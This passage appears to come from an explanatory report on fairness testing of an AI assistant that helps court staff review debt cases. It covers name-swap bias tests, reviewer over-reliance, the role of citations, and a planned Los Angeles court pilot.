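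If reviewers were equally skilled for every group and responded to the advice in the same way, a gap of less than 2 points in the assistant's accuracy would cause a gap of less than 2 points in the reviewers' accuracy. But they might respond differently depending on the group. In the skin disease experiment, a model that was about equally accurate across skin tones still widened the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy. A court attorney could also check the assistant's warnings more carefully for some defendants than for others, much as some judges followed risk scores selectively.

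Swapping only the names in a file isolates the effect of the name, but it cannot detect a gap that arises because groups have different kinds of files. If one group's debts more often came from lenders with poor scans or incomplete records, the assistant might make more mistakes for that group and still pass the test. Worledge and colleagues recommend testing whether addresses and spending patterns affect the assistant's recommendations.

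### What might keep a gap small

The assistant's citations let reviewers check its advice against the documents. This could limit a gap by helping people catch the tool's mistakes and by giving them something firmer to rely on than their impression of the defendant. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which verifiable explanations reduced over-reliance. However, all the assisted reviewers in the analysis saw citations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. Adding a third group that saw recommendations without citations would make that possible.

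Clear rules may also help. Worledge and colleagues suggest that factual questions leave less room for bias than requests for a language model's opinion. This is plausible, but they did not run the name test on a vaguer task for comparison. The rules were also not always clear. Annotators agreed on the last payment date in only 88% of cases, about the same as the tool's accuracy on that requirement, so some of its apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

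High accuracy limits the accuracy gap between groups only if it holds within every group. The tool is wrong about 7% of the time overall, but if one group made up 10% of cases and all the mistakes fell on that group, the tool would be wrong about that group roughly 70% of the time. Given the results of the name test, names alone are unlikely to concentrate mistakes this way, but the tool's accuracy on real files from each group has not been measured.

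According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), the team is piloting the assistant with the Los Angeles court. Worledge and colleagues plan to spend a year there studying its long-term effects on the review of debt cases. Comparing staff decisions with and without the assistant would measure the gap between groups of real defendants, which the name test could not do.
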